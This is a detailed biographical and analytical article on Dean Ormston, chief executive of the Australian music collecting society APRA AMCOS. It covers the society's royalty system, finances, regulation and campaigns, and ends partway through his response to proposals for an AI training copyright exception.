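# Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS

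## What APRA AMCOS does and how songwriters are paid

Dean Ormston is the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, which licenses music and collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand. He took the post in mid-2018. Since May 2025 he has also chaired CISAC, the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers, which is the world body for such organisations. He takes part in the debate over generative AI because his members write and publish songs, and training systems to produce text, images, sound or music normally involves copying large collections of existing works.

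APRA AMCOS is a collecting society: a body that licenses copyright works on behalf of many owners, collects the fees and pays them out as royalties. A songwriter cannot strike a separate deal with every pub, gym and radio station that might play a song, and a pub owner cannot track down the writer of every song on a playlist. In mid-2026 APRA had 135,344 members and AMCOS 38,389, according to APRA AMCOS's *Year in Review* for 2025-26. The society gives its combined membership as "135,000-plus", so most AMCOS members must belong to APRA as well. (APRA here is the Australasian Performing Right Association. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, a financial regulator with the same initials, has no connection with it.)

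### Two copyrights and two rights

A recorded song has two copyrights. One protects the music and lyrics. The songwriter owns it at first, but often signs over all or part of it to a music publisher, a company that promotes and administers songs. The other protects the recording of a particular performance and usually belongs to a record label or the artist. A cover version has its own recording copyright, but the song copyright keeps the same owner. Anyone who copies a recording, including an AI developer, therefore copies both the song and the recording, which may have different owners.

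APRA AMCOS deals only with songs. The Phonographic Performance Company of Australia (PPCA) licenses recordings for broadcast and for playing in public. Since 2019, the two organisations have sold businesses a joint licence through OneMusic Australia.

The song copyright divides again, into a performing right and a mechanical right. APRA licenses the performing right, which covers performing a song in public, such as at a concert, or transmitting it, such as by radio. AMCOS, the Australasian Mechanical Copyright Owners Society, licenses the mechanical right, which covers copying a song, for example onto a vinyl record or a server. Streaming needs both rights because the service stores copies of the song and also transmits it. APRA's *Annual Transparency Report* for 2024-25, which covers both companies, lists A$184.7 million of digital revenue for APRA and A$219.6 million for AMCOS. AMCOS received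 only A$2.5 million from discs and other physical products.

Six Australian publishers set up APRA in 1926, as radio was spreading. That November it issued its first licence, for a hall on King Island in Tasmania, and the island's council still holds it. AMCOS followed in 1979. In 1997 the two formed an alliance under which APRA runs AMCOS's daily business for a management fee. They remain separate companies with separate boards and accounts, and "APRA AMCOS" is their group name. Because APRA runs AMCOS, Ormston's appointment made him chief executive of both, Paine reported in *APRA AMCOS appoints Dean Ormston CEO*.

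### From licence to royalty

A songwriter who joins APRA assigns it the performing right in her songs, which gives APRA the right to license them in her place. Joining AMCOS is optional, and she can choose the purposes for which it administers her mechanical right. She or her publisher then registers each song. Members can take back control of some works and deal directly with music users, through a process APRA simplified under pressure from the competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

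A business that plays music in public, even in the background, needs the copyright owner's permission, according to the ACCC's *Mood Media and Stingray Group to conduct joint negotiations with APRA AMCOS*. It gets that permission through a blanket licence, which covers APRA AMCOS's whole catalogue for a set fee. Broadcasters and streaming services take blanket licences too. The fee is a lump sum, so APRA AMCOS has to work out whose songs earned it.

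It does so with three kinds of data, defined in a standard that CISAC maintains. "Census" data lists every work the licensee used. "Sample" data lists a representative part. "Analogous" data comes from a similar source when the licensee's own use is too hard to record. In 2024-25 APRA distributed 88% of its money on census data, 9% on sample data and 3% on analogous data, and the AMCOS figures were similar.

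The method is fairly exact for the largest users. Streaming services report what they played, and APRA distributes concert fees according to the setlist, so money from a stadium show goes to the writers of the songs performed there. Concert royalties therefore rise and fall with ticket sales. Hypebot's *Australia’s Live Music Market Is Healthy. Its Artist Pipeline Is Not* (2026) describes strong demand for acts such as Ed Sheeran and Oasis and weaker sales for mid-tier tours.

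Music in small venues is harder to track. Musicians file their own reports after gigs. In 2025-26, 8,002 members filed 178,571 reports, and the society paid out A$7.4 million based on them. Listening devices in bars, shops and nightclubs identified another 1.2 million hours of music. The music played in restaurants is mostly not measured. Most of their fees go into a pool for background music, and in 2024-25 APRA divided that pool 46.7% on data from Spotify and Apple, 28.9% on radio playlists and 24.4% on reports from background music suppliers. So a café that plays only little-known local bands mostly pays the writers of music that is popular elsewhere. Revenue from restaurants is small but growing, and rose 75% in 2025-26 to A$10.1 million.

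Software then matches the reported uses to registered songs, and staff research what the software cannot identify. APRA publishes a list of songs that are unidentified, unclaimed or in dispute so that members can come forward. If nobody does, it may eventually distribute the fees according to comparable music use, which in practice gives them to other members. APRA holds disputed money until the claimants agree. Because the whole cycle takes time, the payments APRA made between July 2024 and June 2025 came mostly from licensing activity in calendar year 2024.

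When a German radio station plays the song, GEMA, the German society, collects the fee and passes it to APRA, which pays the writer. APRA likewise collects fees for foreign writers and passes them to those writers' societies. In 2024-25 it received A$94.8 million from other societies and sent them A$132.2 million. Of those totals, A$32.5 million came from the United States and A$75.1 million went there.

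CISAC links the societies that make these exchanges, maintains common standards and lobbies for creators' rights. It does not sell licences. Its member societies collect over $15 billion in royalties, according to GEMA's *APRA and CISAC celebrate 100 years of protecting creators’ rights*. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, November 2026) reports that worldwide collections rose by just over 11% to a record, helped by exceptional income at the MLC, the American body for mechanical royalties.

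### Where the money goes

For 2024-25, APRA AMCOS reported group revenue of A$787.9 million, of which A$683.4 million was distributable to members and other rights holders. The remaining A$104.5 million was 13.3% of revenue.

That difference is entirely operating costs, A$78.5 million for APRA and A$25.9 million for AMCOS. APRA's expenses were A$101.4 million before it subtracted the management fee AMCOS pays it, an adjustment that avoids counting the same staff and systems twice in the group total. APRA also lists A$5.5 million deducted for grants and music programs, but does not state whether this is part of its expenses or comes out of the distributable sum.

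APRA's expenses took 15.07% of its revenue, while AMCOS charged an effective commission of 7.77%. Running APRA probably takes a larger share because it also has to license and monitor tens of thousands of small premises, whereas AMCOS earns more than four-fifths of its licence revenue from digital services.

| A$ million | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| APRA revenue | 521.3 | 557.2 |
| AMCOS revenue | 266.6 | 300.2 |
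| Group revenue | 787.9 | 857.4 |
| Operating costs | 104.5 | 101.7 |
| Distributable to rights holders | 683.4 | 755.7 |
| Costs as share of revenue | 13.26% | 11.86% |

In 2025-26, the latest year, revenue grew by A$69.5 million while costs fell slightly, so the distributable share rose to 88.1%.

The society attributed 51.3% of its 2024-25 revenue to "digital streaming", but that share matches the entire digital income of both companies, A$404.3 million. This total includes music services such as Spotify, video services such as Netflix, user-uploaded video, social media and downloads. Subscription video alone brought in A$88.2 million. Digital revenue rose a further 12.5% in 2025-26, which would put it at about 53% of the total.

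Among Australian recipients, APRA divides its payments fairly evenly between writers and publishers, while AMCOS pays publishers far more. In 2024-25, APRA paid Australian writers A$116.5 million and Australian publishers A$132.6 million. AMCOS paid Australian publishers A$221.5 million, 92% of its distributions, and Australian writers A$4.7 million. Writers with publishing deals receive their share of mechanical royalties later, from the publisher, under the terms of their deals. Not all the money paid to "Australian" publishers stays in Australia. The category would include the local arms of multinational companies, and more than 91% of the music Australians streamed in 2025-26 came from abroad.

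In 2025-26, 63,880 members earned royalties in Australia, equivalent to less than half of APRA's membership.

Royalties that the society has collected but not yet paid are separate from the 13%. In June 2025 the two companies held A$419.1 million of them, of which A$363.1 million was awaiting distribution and A$56.0 million was unidentified or in dispute. In May 2026, The Music reported, the society responded to complaints from some members about unpaid royalties. APRA AMCOS's *Statement on royalty payments and collection* (2026), updated in October, put APRA's royalties payable at A$238.5 million and rejected any suggestion that it could not or would not pay them. The payment cycle plausibly explains most of such a balance, since money from one year's music use is paid out over the next. However, the totals don't show how long a particular sum has been waiting, so they can't settle an individual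 member's complaint. Members have a right under the society's constitution to inspect records about their own works on seven business days' notice, though the society warns that full access may take several weeks.

### Checks on a near-monopoly

APRA holds the performing rights in virtually all music played in Australia, according to an ACCC announcement carried by Pittwater Online News, *ACCC proposes better protections for licensees and creators under music licensing arrangements* (2025). Thousands of competing songwriters hand their rights to one seller, which sets a single price for all of them. Such an arrangement would normally risk breaching competition law. APRA operates under an exemption called authorisation, which the ACCC may grant when it is satisfied that the public benefit outweighs the detriment, according to its *APRA required to improve transparency of music licensing and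 royalties*. APRA has had some form of authorisation since 1999.

A single licence spares the 145,000 licensees the ACCC counted in 2020 from negotiating song by song. But APRA also has significant market power. The ACCC (2020) concluded that stopping APRA from taking members' rights exclusively would change little, because many users would still have no feasible alternative to an APRA licence and APRA would probably keep that power. The ACCC has therefore allowed the arrangement, with conditions.

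One earlier authorisation required a new dispute resolution scheme, because APRA's existing process had deterred small licensees, being formal and seeming to lack independence. The 2020 conditions focused on transparency in licensing and distribution. In December 2025 the ACCC proposed extending the exemption for five more years with stronger conditions on accountability, and APRA has since welcomed a decision to renew it for that period.

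The ACCC does not set APRA's fees. A user who thinks a fee unreasonable can go to the Copyright Tribunal, which can determine the terms of a licence. In a dispute over recordings between PPCA and the commercial radio industry, both sides called lay and expert witnesses before the Copyright Tribunal of Australia (2025) gave its reasons on 10 December 2025. A café could not afford a case like that. Some users bargain together instead to strengthen their position. Live Performance Australia, which represents the live events industry, has the ACCC's permission to negotiate for its members until July 2033.

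Members have a different check, because they elect the directors of both boards. Licensees have no vote. APRA's board has seats for writers and for publishers. The Music Network reported that the songwriter Jenny Morris kept the APRA chair at the 2025 elections, with the publisher Damian Trotter as deputy. The AMCOS chair, Jaime Gough, runs Concord Music Publishing's Australian and New Zealand business and also sits on APRA's board. Writers and publishers can want different things. That could matter for AI training, if the society is able to license it at all, because training mainly concerns copying and so the mechanical right.

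New Zealand members belong to the same two companies, and a New Zealand writer, Bic Runga, has a seat on the APRA board. But New Zealand has its own copyright act, copyright tribunal and competition regulator, and the ACCC's authorisation has no force there. APRA and AMCOS also publish separate New Zealand financial reports. The New Zealand market is much smaller, with 18.6 billion music streams in 2025-26 against Australia's 107 billion. It also depends even more on foreign songs. New Zealand members' share of streaming there was 4.0%, compared with 8.5% for Australian members in Australia.

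## Career from music teacher to chief executive

Ormston trained as a music teacher. He studied piano privately as a boy but took no formal music classes at high school, according to the University of Canberra's alumni profile *A lesson in music with Dean Ormston*. The school's music teacher still encouraged him to consider music education, and he passed the audition for a Bachelor of Education in Secondary Music. He studied partly at the Canberra School of Music and completed the degree in 1987. His lecturers included the composer Larry Sitsky and the pianist Geoffrey Tozer.

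He then taught at Ginninderra High School in Canberra, where more than 200 students played in concert and jazz bands, largely outside school hours. The university says both that he taught at Ginninderra for four years and that he was a high school music teacher for seven. The seven years may include a stint in London, but that is a guess.

After London he came home to study marketing and took a job at APRA as a licensing representative, meaning to stay only until he had sorted out his plans. The profile dates from about 2017 and puts his time at the society at 21 years, so he probably started around 1996, about a year before APRA began running AMCOS.

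He held five positions in those 21 years. *Power 50* (Chrisfield, 2019) dates the last, head of member services, to 2014. Besides looking after the society's members, then numbering 90,000, and distributing their royalties, his group of about 130 people handled communications, events, music exports, live music and government relations. He also spent ten years on the board of Screenrights, a collecting society for film and television, and became vice chair of the Australian Copyright Council in 2009.

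The lobbying taught him to use economic figures. He told the university that it was important to argue for music's cultural value, but that "persuading politicians to act is often easier when armed with economic stats". By then, APRA AMCOS had commissioned two studies from the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in 2012 and 2016, on what music in venues contributes to the economy and what tax relief would do for it. The International Institute of Communications' *Dean Ormston* credits him with initiating research on both subjects.

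### Succession and growth

APRA AMCOS announced Ormston's promotion to chief executive on 9 October 2017, according to The Music's *APRA AMCOS Announces New CEO Ahead Of Brett Cottle's Departure* (2017). Brett Cottle, chief executive since 1990, would leave on 30 June 2018 and Ormston would start the next day. APRA AMCOS chose Ormston, who had worked there for two decades, after what it called an "exhaustive global search". Ian James, who chaired AMCOS, singled out Ormston's ability to argue the case for music creators in government.

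He took over a business that was already growing fast. Revenue had risen 16% to A$386.6 million in 2016-17, and digital royalties accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. In 2017-18, Cottle's last year, revenue reached A$420.2 million and digital income passed broadcast income for the first time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *APRA AMCOS posts record annual revenue of A$420.2 million*. By 2025-26, revenue had roughly doubled from that level, without adjusting for inflation.

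Ormston can take only some of the credit for the revenue growth. Digital income was A$134.5 million in 2017-18 and had tripled by 2024-25, accounting for nearly three-quarters of the total growth. Any competently run society would probably have gained most of that as people took up streaming. The share of revenue left for rights holders is a better guide to management, and for years it barely moved. In 2018-19, his first full year, it was 87.1% (A$410.9 million of A$471.8 million), on the figures in The Music Network's *APRA’s Dean Ormston talks record year, ‘Netflix effect’ and international revenue*. Six years later it was 86.7%, because costs had grown slightly faster than revenue despite the much larger scale. The share did not clearly improve until 2025-26.

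### OneMusic Australia

OneMusic Australia, the first big project to open under Ormston, launched on 1 July 2019, although formal work on it had begun under Cottle in December 2016. Before the launch, a shop that played recorded music needed separate licences from APRA AMCOS and PPCA. OneMusic merged the two, as New Zealand had done in 2013.

Ormston told Brandle (2019), in *Dean Ormston talks OneMusic Australia launch*, that the split made sense to the music industry but confused and frustrated customers. Some businesses had bought one licence without realising they needed both. Now they could get a quote and pay online, much as they would for insurance. OneMusic Australia's *Business to benefit from simplified music licensing from 1 July 2019* (2019) promised to halve the administration time and listed 25 schemes for different kinds of business. The two organisations had consulted more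 than 50 industry associations on the new schemes and planned to move more than 140,000 licensed locations to them within a year.

Many licensees cared more about the price. In February 2019 the Shopping Centre Council of Australia warned the ACCC of potentially substantial fee rises. Ormston replied that some businesses would pay more and others less. He acknowledged an increase for retailers, the first in ten years and phased in over several years, which he called a "price rectification". He added that a business surprised by its new invoice had probably been paying too little.

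The dispute continued into the ACCC's 18-month review of APRA's exemption from competition law. SmartCompany reported that the small business ombudsman, Kate Carnell, and the Council of Small Business Organisations of Australia had raised concerns, and that the council's chief executive, Peter Strong, had called APRA a "shadow regulator". Some of APRA's smaller members also complained that they couldn't see how it divided the money.

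Ormston defended APRA AMCOS's use of estimates by telling Brandle that a café with three or four staff can't reasonably report every track it plays, and that checking the reports would cost too much relative to the fee. That doesn't explain how the estimates work, which was closer to what the members were asking.

In 2020 the ACCC renewed the exemption for four years instead of the five APRA had requested. APRA had to publish its method for calculating each category of licence fee and explain any increase above inflation, but it did not have to cut fees. Strong welcomed the decision and said time would tell whether fees would fall.

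### The pandemic and the 2022 review

Ormston had expected OneMusic's full effect on revenue to show in 2020-21, but by then COVID-19 restrictions had closed many of the businesses that paid for it. APRA AMCOS (2021) reported that concert and event fees across Australia and New Zealand fell from A$24.9 million in 2018-19 to A$5.1 million in 2020-21, and that total public performance fees dropped to two-thirds of their earlier level. Group revenue still reached a record A$506.9 million because people at home kept streaming. Ormston acknowledged to members that the result would mean little to those who earned their living from performing live.

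The society reduced licence fees for gyms, cinemas and other businesses that had to close. It also began paying live performance royalties quarterly instead of annually, and in May 2020 it offered members grants of A$2,000, according to The Music Network. Cash grants over the financial year, backed by government money, came to A$490,000, about 2.5% of the fall in annual concert fees. Only governments could replace income on that scale. Music industry leaders met the prime minister, Scott Morrison, by video in June 2020, and APRA AMCOS lobbied for a longer and wider JobKeeper, the federal wage subsidy.

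In September 2022, consultants published *Raising Their Voices*, an independent review of sexual harm, harassment and discrimination in Australian contemporary music. The review drew on a survey of almost 1,300 people and the accounts of more than 300, according to APRA AMCOS (2022). The review found high rates of sexual harassment and bullying and made 17 recommendations, according to *Raising their voices*, a summary on the government-backed site Respect@Work.

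Six days after the review was published, Ormston apologised at an industry breakfast in Brisbane on behalf of the industry, APRA AMCOS and himself as its chief executive. Brandle (2022) reports in *Dean Ormston Calls For United Industry In Light of ‘Confronting’ Review* that he said some of the harm went beyond what the review had documented. He had attended the meeting of industry figures 18 months earlier that led to the review. APRA AMCOS had meanwhile reviewed its policies on harassment and bullying, and its directors had signed a statement of the conduct it expects.

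It is hard to tell from outside whether conduct in the industry has improved since, but APRA AMCOS does publish figures on who joins it. According to its *25-26 Year in Review*, women made up 23.3% of its songwriter and composer members in 2025-26 and 27.5% of new ones, so their share will rise slowly if recruitment continues at that rate.

### Tax relief for live music

At the same breakfast, Ormston asked for a national music agency modelled on Screen Australia and for tax offsets for live music. The agency, Music Australia, now exists and helps fund some of APRA AMCOS's own programs. The federal tax offset is still a proposal, though APRA AMCOS has sought one since 2016.

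The offset would refund part of what venues and artists spend on staging live music, much as the existing Producer Offset does for film and television production. APRA AMCOS argues for it mainly on economic grounds. APRA AMCOS (2022) released a study by BIS Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, which projected 203,200 extra gigs a year, A$205 million more income for musicians and 7,400 jobs. Later modelling of a 20% rebate raised those estimates to up to 322,500 gigs, A$294 million and 10,800 jobs. The society now asks for a 30% rebate.

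APRA AMCOS commissioned the 2022 study, and its members would earn royalties from the extra gigs. According to APRA AMCOS's *Economic impact of tax offsets on the live music industry*, the researchers surveyed 325 hospitality venues. Venues have an obvious interest in tax relief. The projected income and jobs must also be weighed against the tax revenue the government would give up. The forecasts may still be right, but they are a lobby group's estimates, and the Treasury would need to make its own.

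When APRA AMCOS reported A$740 million of revenue for 2023-24, it warned in *Record $740m revenue announced, but live local music crisis continues* that a generation might miss out on seeing new acts live. Yet Australia had 5,099 licensed live music venues in 2026, only 59 fewer than in 2018. Because the population grew, the number of venues per million people fell further, from 206 to 182. Venue counts also don't measure how often each venue puts on a band, which is what the offset is meant to change.

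A federal parliamentary committee has urged the government to investigate an offset. Tasmania has gone further, with a pilot that offers pubs, hotels and clubs a rebate of 50% of their verified spending on live music. The pilot should provide evidence, which has been lacking, of what venues do when they get the money.

### Exports and songwriting in schools

Ormston also wants Australia to become a net exporter of music, earning more from its songs abroad than it pays for foreign ones. He told Reid (2021), in *APRA AMCOS CEO's big ambition for Australia*, that the only major net exporters were the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden. He took Sweden as his model because it is a small country with a long line of writers who supply hits to foreign artists.

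As a teacher, Ormston had found that the curriculum was built around classical music and offered little to students who might make a career in contemporary music. He argued that if schools taught more songwriting, students would hear about royalties and their parents might stop assuming that musicians earn nothing. APRA AMCOS's SongMakers program sends professional songwriters and producers into schools. In 2025-26 it ran 87 workshops for more than 1,300 participants, who wrote and recorded about 350 songs. APRA AMCOS also runs SongHubs, a series of intensive songwriting camps for established writers. Over ten years, the New Zealand camps have produced more than 400 songs, about one in five of which were released commercially.

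Sounds Australia, the export program, helps acts play at overseas industry showcases. BIGSOUND's conference biography, *Dean Ormston*, lists it among the programs developed under his leadership. But it began in 2009, nine years before he became chief executive, and SongMakers was also running before he took that job. He was responsible for exports as head of member services, so "expanded" is probably fairer than "developed".

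In 2019 an Australian parliamentary committee's *Report on the Inquiry into the Australian Music Industry* recommended more federal money for Sounds Australia and backed the industry's goal of a 5% share of the global music market by 2030. APRA AMCOS's international revenue has since more than doubled, from A$47.3 million in 2018-19 to A$107.3 million in 2025-26. Ormston has partly credited Sounds Australia for earlier growth, but some of the recent rise came from established names that did not need an industry showcase. In 2024-25 APRA AMCOS attributed the growth to an AC/DC tour, the children's series *Bluey* and the film *Moana 2*. By one measure the industry's goal is still some way off, because that year APRA sent foreign societies A$37.4 million more than it received from them.

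### Local music on radio and streaming

Australian commercial radio stations must play a minimum share of Australian music. The quota is as high as 25%, depending on the station's format, which each station chooses for itself from undefined categories. A "Classic Rock" station must play 20%, and an "Easy Gold" station 10%. APRA AMCOS wanted 25% from every music-focused station. Commercial Radio Australia, the broadcasters' association, objected that a universal quota would force talk stations to play music and that some genres have too little Australian material. The committee's answer was to apply the 25% only to the music a station plays, with exemptions for specialist formats.

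Streaming services had no local content quota. In March 2018, three months before he became chief executive, Ormston called for at least 25% Australian content in the playlists that services such as Spotify and Apple Music compile locally, according to The Music Network's *APRA AMCOS calls for 25% local content quota from streaming services* (2018). This was narrower than a radio quota because it didn't cover music that listeners chose for themselves. He told a parliamentary inquiry that year that streaming needed "a more creative approach" than radio, The Music reported, and APRA AMCOS was discussing voluntary benchmarks with the services.

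Spotify's local managing director, Jane Huxley, told the committee that its Australian editors already made playlists of local music and that anyone who wanted it could easily find it. The company argued that quotas contradict the purpose of a service that responds to each user's taste. The committee agreed that quotas would be impractical for on-demand streaming and encouraged the benchmarks instead.

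Songs by APRA AMCOS's Australian members then fell from 13.6% of Australian audio streams in 2020-21 to 9.5% in 2024-25, which APRA AMCOS announced as a 31% drop relative to the earlier share. Data from IFPI, the record industry's global body, also shows a decline. Australian artists' share fell from 12% in 2021 to 8% in 2024 in a report by the Australia Institute, a think tank, according to APRA AMCOS (2025). IFPI counts performers and APRA AMCOS counts songwriters, so the decline is unlikely to result from how either measures the share.

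Plays of Australian members' songs must have dropped by about a tenth in 2025-26, because total streams rose only 0.6%, too little to offset the fall in the local share to 8.5%.

Ormston blames recommendation algorithms, which he says favour scale and therefore international music. The Australia Institute says more specifically that the algorithms recognise language but not nationality. That helps a Danish singer in Denmark but leaves an Australian competing with American stars. This would explain why local music is strong in many non-English-speaking markets. Ormston also argues that quality can't be the problem, because Australian songs are earning record sums overseas. But those earnings don't show how much of the problem is due to algorithms rather than listeners' own choices or the volume of new music, which APRA AMCOS itself lists as a cause.

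His demands have hardened as the numbers have worsened. In November 2025 he was still asking platforms and the industry to work together, with more local curation and algorithms that take account of geography. By October 2026 APRA AMCOS wanted every platform to meet minimum Australian music requirements within three years, in line with the top radio quotas, or pay a levy. Spotify's old objection would be strongest against a minimum share of everything people play, since listeners can search for whatever they like. It is weaker against a minimum for playlists and recommendations, which the services put together themselves. Any such rule would also have to define whose music counts as Australian. The radio code classifies music by its performer, so an Australian song recorded by a foreign star does not count towards a station's quota, although it earns royalties for one of Ormston's members.

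## How AI became part of the job, 2023 to 2025

One of Ormston's earliest public statements on generative AI is an undated letter to members, *A message from Dean Ormston, CEO*, which he wrote between July 2023 and May 2024. In it he asked for "Consent, Credit, Compensation", meaning that developers should get permission before they copy a song, acknowledge whose work they used and pay for it.

Ormston wanted songwriters to share in the money from AI, not to stop the technology. He wrote that many members had used some form of AI for years and that AI platforms were going to spread anyway. His main complaint was that developers would not disclose what they had copied. Songwriters can't ask for a fee or sue if they don't know that a model was trained on their songs.

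In October 2023, APRA AMCOS made a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*. The society wanted voluntary licensing, backed by legal duties to disclose, pay and resolve disputes. As a precedent for payment, it cited Australia's existing statutory licences, under which copyright owners receive a fee but cannot refuse the use of their work.

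The society also endorsed an international open letter on text and data mining (TDM) exceptions, which let AI developers copy works for computer analysis without permission or payment. The letter objected to them only where owners had no effective way to opt out. Two years later the society opposed any TDM exception.

In December 2023 the federal government announced the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG), through which it consults on AI and copyright. An alliance of 21 creative organisations welcomed the move in ARIA's *Australian Creators Welcome Establishment of Copyright and AI Reference Group* (2023). By May 2024 Ormston was on CAIRG's steering committee, according to APRA AMCOS (2024).

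### Copying and competition

AI training affects a collecting society's business in two ways. The first is through copying, which AMCOS licenses. A developer that needs permission to copy songs for training is a potential customer, much like a new streaming service, but AMCOS can't sell it a training licence if the law lets it copy the songs for free.

The second effect comes from the trained model's output. An advertiser who can generate a jingle may not hire a composer. APRA AMCOS warned in its 2023 submission that streaming platforms might favour AI imitations of popular artists because they would owe no royalties on them. The society's income might not fall at once, because a broadcaster with a blanket licence pays for the whole catalogue even if it swaps some of the music for AI tracks. But the broadcaster could argue for a lower fee at the next negotiation.

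Copyright gives songwriters much more control over copying than over competition. It protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, according to the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of a federal economic inquiry. So an AI song that follows the conventions of a genre without reproducing anyone's melody or lyrics probably doesn't infringe copyright. APRA AMCOS accepted in 2023 that some uses might not infringe, but argued that they were still unfair. In practice, the society has to use its control over copying to win payment for both copying and competition. Even then, a licence fee shared among thousands of writers would not replace the income a composer loses when a client uses AI to make a jingle.

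Its control over copying also stops at Australia's border. In July 2024 Ormston called Australia's copyright laws "clear, simple and fit for purpose" and said that copying works without permission was unlawful (Varvaris, 2024, *APRA AMCOS Responds To NSW Government's Stance On Greater Protection For Artists*). That is broadly right for AI training in Australia, but most training happens overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's computing power for AI in May 2025. If a developer copies an Australian songwriter's work there, the songwriter has to rely on American law.

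Evidence that developers had access to Australian songs has since become more concrete. Noise11 (2026) reported that The Atlantic had examined four large music datasets circulating among AI developers and made them searchable by artist. Ormston named Midnight Oil, Sia, Crowded House, Lorde and Yothu Yindi among the artists affected. A song's presence in a dataset does not prove that a particular company trained on it, so he keeps asking for disclosure.

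### The 2024 forecast

APRA AMCOS paid the German consultancy Goldmedia to study how AI would affect its members. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* (2024) drew on a survey of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers, about 3.6% of the membership, in May and June of that year. The society had invited every member and said it would use the answers in talks with governments, so people with strong views were probably more likely to reply.

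Some 38% of respondents had used AI in their work, and 54% agreed that it could support human creativity. But 95% said developers must ask permission before using works to train AI, 96% wanted that use disclosed, and 93% wanted copyright holders to share in the proceeds.

In the most quoted result, 82% of respondents agreed that AI "could lead to music creators no longer being able to make a living". The statement was about a possible effect on music creators in general, not respondents' own living, and 27% of respondents agreed only "somewhat". When Goldmedia asked respondents how much of their own work AI would replace by 2028, the most common answer, given by 40%, was a fifth or less.

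To forecast the losses, Goldmedia first projected what writers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand would earn without generative AI. It then used APRA AMCOS data, the survey and interviews to estimate how much of each type of revenue, such as streaming, television, live music and background music in shops, AI would replace by 2028. Goldmedia expected the largest losses in generic music, such as stock tracks for television and social media. Across all categories, it estimated that up to 23% of revenue, or A$227 million, would be at risk in 2028. The often-quoted A$519 million is the total for 2024 to 2028.

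APRA AMCOS's 2025 press release *Tech giants delaying AI innovation, says music industry* equates the A$519 million with 23% of creators' revenues, although the percentage applies only to 2028. The society also attributes the loss to AI platforms operating without licences. But Goldmedia was estimating how much human music AI would replace, and a licensed model could replace it just as well, though licence fees would offset some of the loss.

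The same release wrongly states that 97% of members demanded consent, credit and compensation. That figure is the share who said policymakers should pay more attention to AI and copyright. This mistake matters less, because the correct figures are almost as high. Ormston repeated the error in a letter to members in November 2025. He also cited there the concerns of 89% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander members and 84% of Māori members, but the separate surveys of those groups had only 38 and 53 participants.

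Goldmedia, a consultancy working for an interested party, based its forecast on judgements about a market that barely existed. CISAC's global study, which APRA AMCOS publicised in December 2024, estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. That is close to Goldmedia's figure, but CISAC has the same interest as Goldmedia's client. The Productivity Commission noted that both forecasts were highly uncertain.

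The society's total revenue shows no loss so far. If A$227 million is 23% of revenue, Goldmedia expected about A$987 million in 2028 without AI. Assuming it measured revenue roughly as APRA AMCOS does, revenue would have to grow about 7% a year from A$740 million in 2023-24 to reach that figure. It grew by an average of 7.6% a year over the next two years. Fees from restaurants, which pay for the kind of background music Goldmedia thought easy to replace, also rose sharply.

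That doesn't disprove the forecast. Goldmedia expected almost half of the five-year loss to come in 2028, and nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without AI. The totals also exclude the fees clients pay composers directly for new work, where a jingle writer would probably lose income first.

### The Senate committee and CISAC

APRA AMCOS made a submission to the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which reported in November 2024. The committee recommended requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and to license and pay for them. It also recommended that the government consult on paying creators for commercial AI output that draws on their work. Ormston had been asking for much the same. The recommendations did not bind the government, and a year later Australian music bodies were still calling for disclosure rules.

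CISAC's members met in Sofia on 29 May 2025 and elected Ormston chair of the board. He was the second Australian to hold the post in the confederation's 99 years, according to APRA AMCOS (2025). He succeeded Marcelo Castello Branco of the Brazilian society UBC, who had served for six years. CISAC then had 227 member societies in 116 countries.

AI featured prominently in his statement, which CISAC (2025) published in full. He described a creative economy entering "a new era shaped by AI and global digitalisation". He said every country should maintain strong copyright law and enable creators to share in the value that generative AI produces. He had also asked for a share of the proceeds in his first letter to members. The post gave him another reason to follow copyright disputes abroad, where most AI training was taking place.

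### The case for an exception

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, released the interim report of its inquiry into data and digital technology. The Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It also asked whether copyright law was holding back AI development in Australia, and listed an exception for text and data mining as one option. At that stage it made no recommendation on copyright. It asked for views, as the Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025) explained, but Ormston and others treated the exception as a proposal.

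The TDM exception would have added AI training to fair dealing, Australia's narrow list of purposes for which people may use copyright works without permission. The list includes research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The Productivity Commission explained that even a use for a listed purpose must be fair, which can depend on its effect on the market for the work. Some training might still have required a licence, but establishing which could have taken years of litigation.

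Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, argued that Australia could host data centres for all of Southeast Asia. He said its copyright law was out of step with the United States and Europe and discouraged companies from training or hosting models in Australia. Harlen (2025) reported in *AI versus artists* that Farquhar claimed a copyright exception would bring in billions of dollars of foreign investment.

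The Commission argued that identifying the author of a single blog and agreeing a price could easily cost more than the licence, because one blog is worth almost nothing to an AI developer. A general-purpose model trains on text from millions of websites, and most of their owners are hard to find. The Commission also argued that developers who can't get the material lawfully in Australia will train elsewhere, and that local training could bring investment in infrastructure and produce models better suited to Australian experiences and values.

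The cost argument is convincing for the open web, but the investment argument is weaker. No one had modelled how a text and data mining exception would affect AI investment in Australia, and a British estimate put the gain in the UK at £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the Commission called very modest. Electricity prices and skilled labour also influence where companies train. Australia was less isolated than Farquhar implied, since no country had introduced such an exception since 2022. The Commission also expected most of the economic benefit to come from using AI, which does not require training it in Australia.

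### "They need a licence"

Ormston first responded by telling the Commission to drop the exception and consider attracting investment with tax benefits for companies that committed to transparent, licensed AI development, according to The Music's *APRA AMCOS Blasts Productivity Commission's 'Fair Deal' Exception*. Taxpayers, rather than copyright owners, would then bear the cost of attracting developers. He did not say how large the benefit would have to be to outweigh free copying overseas.

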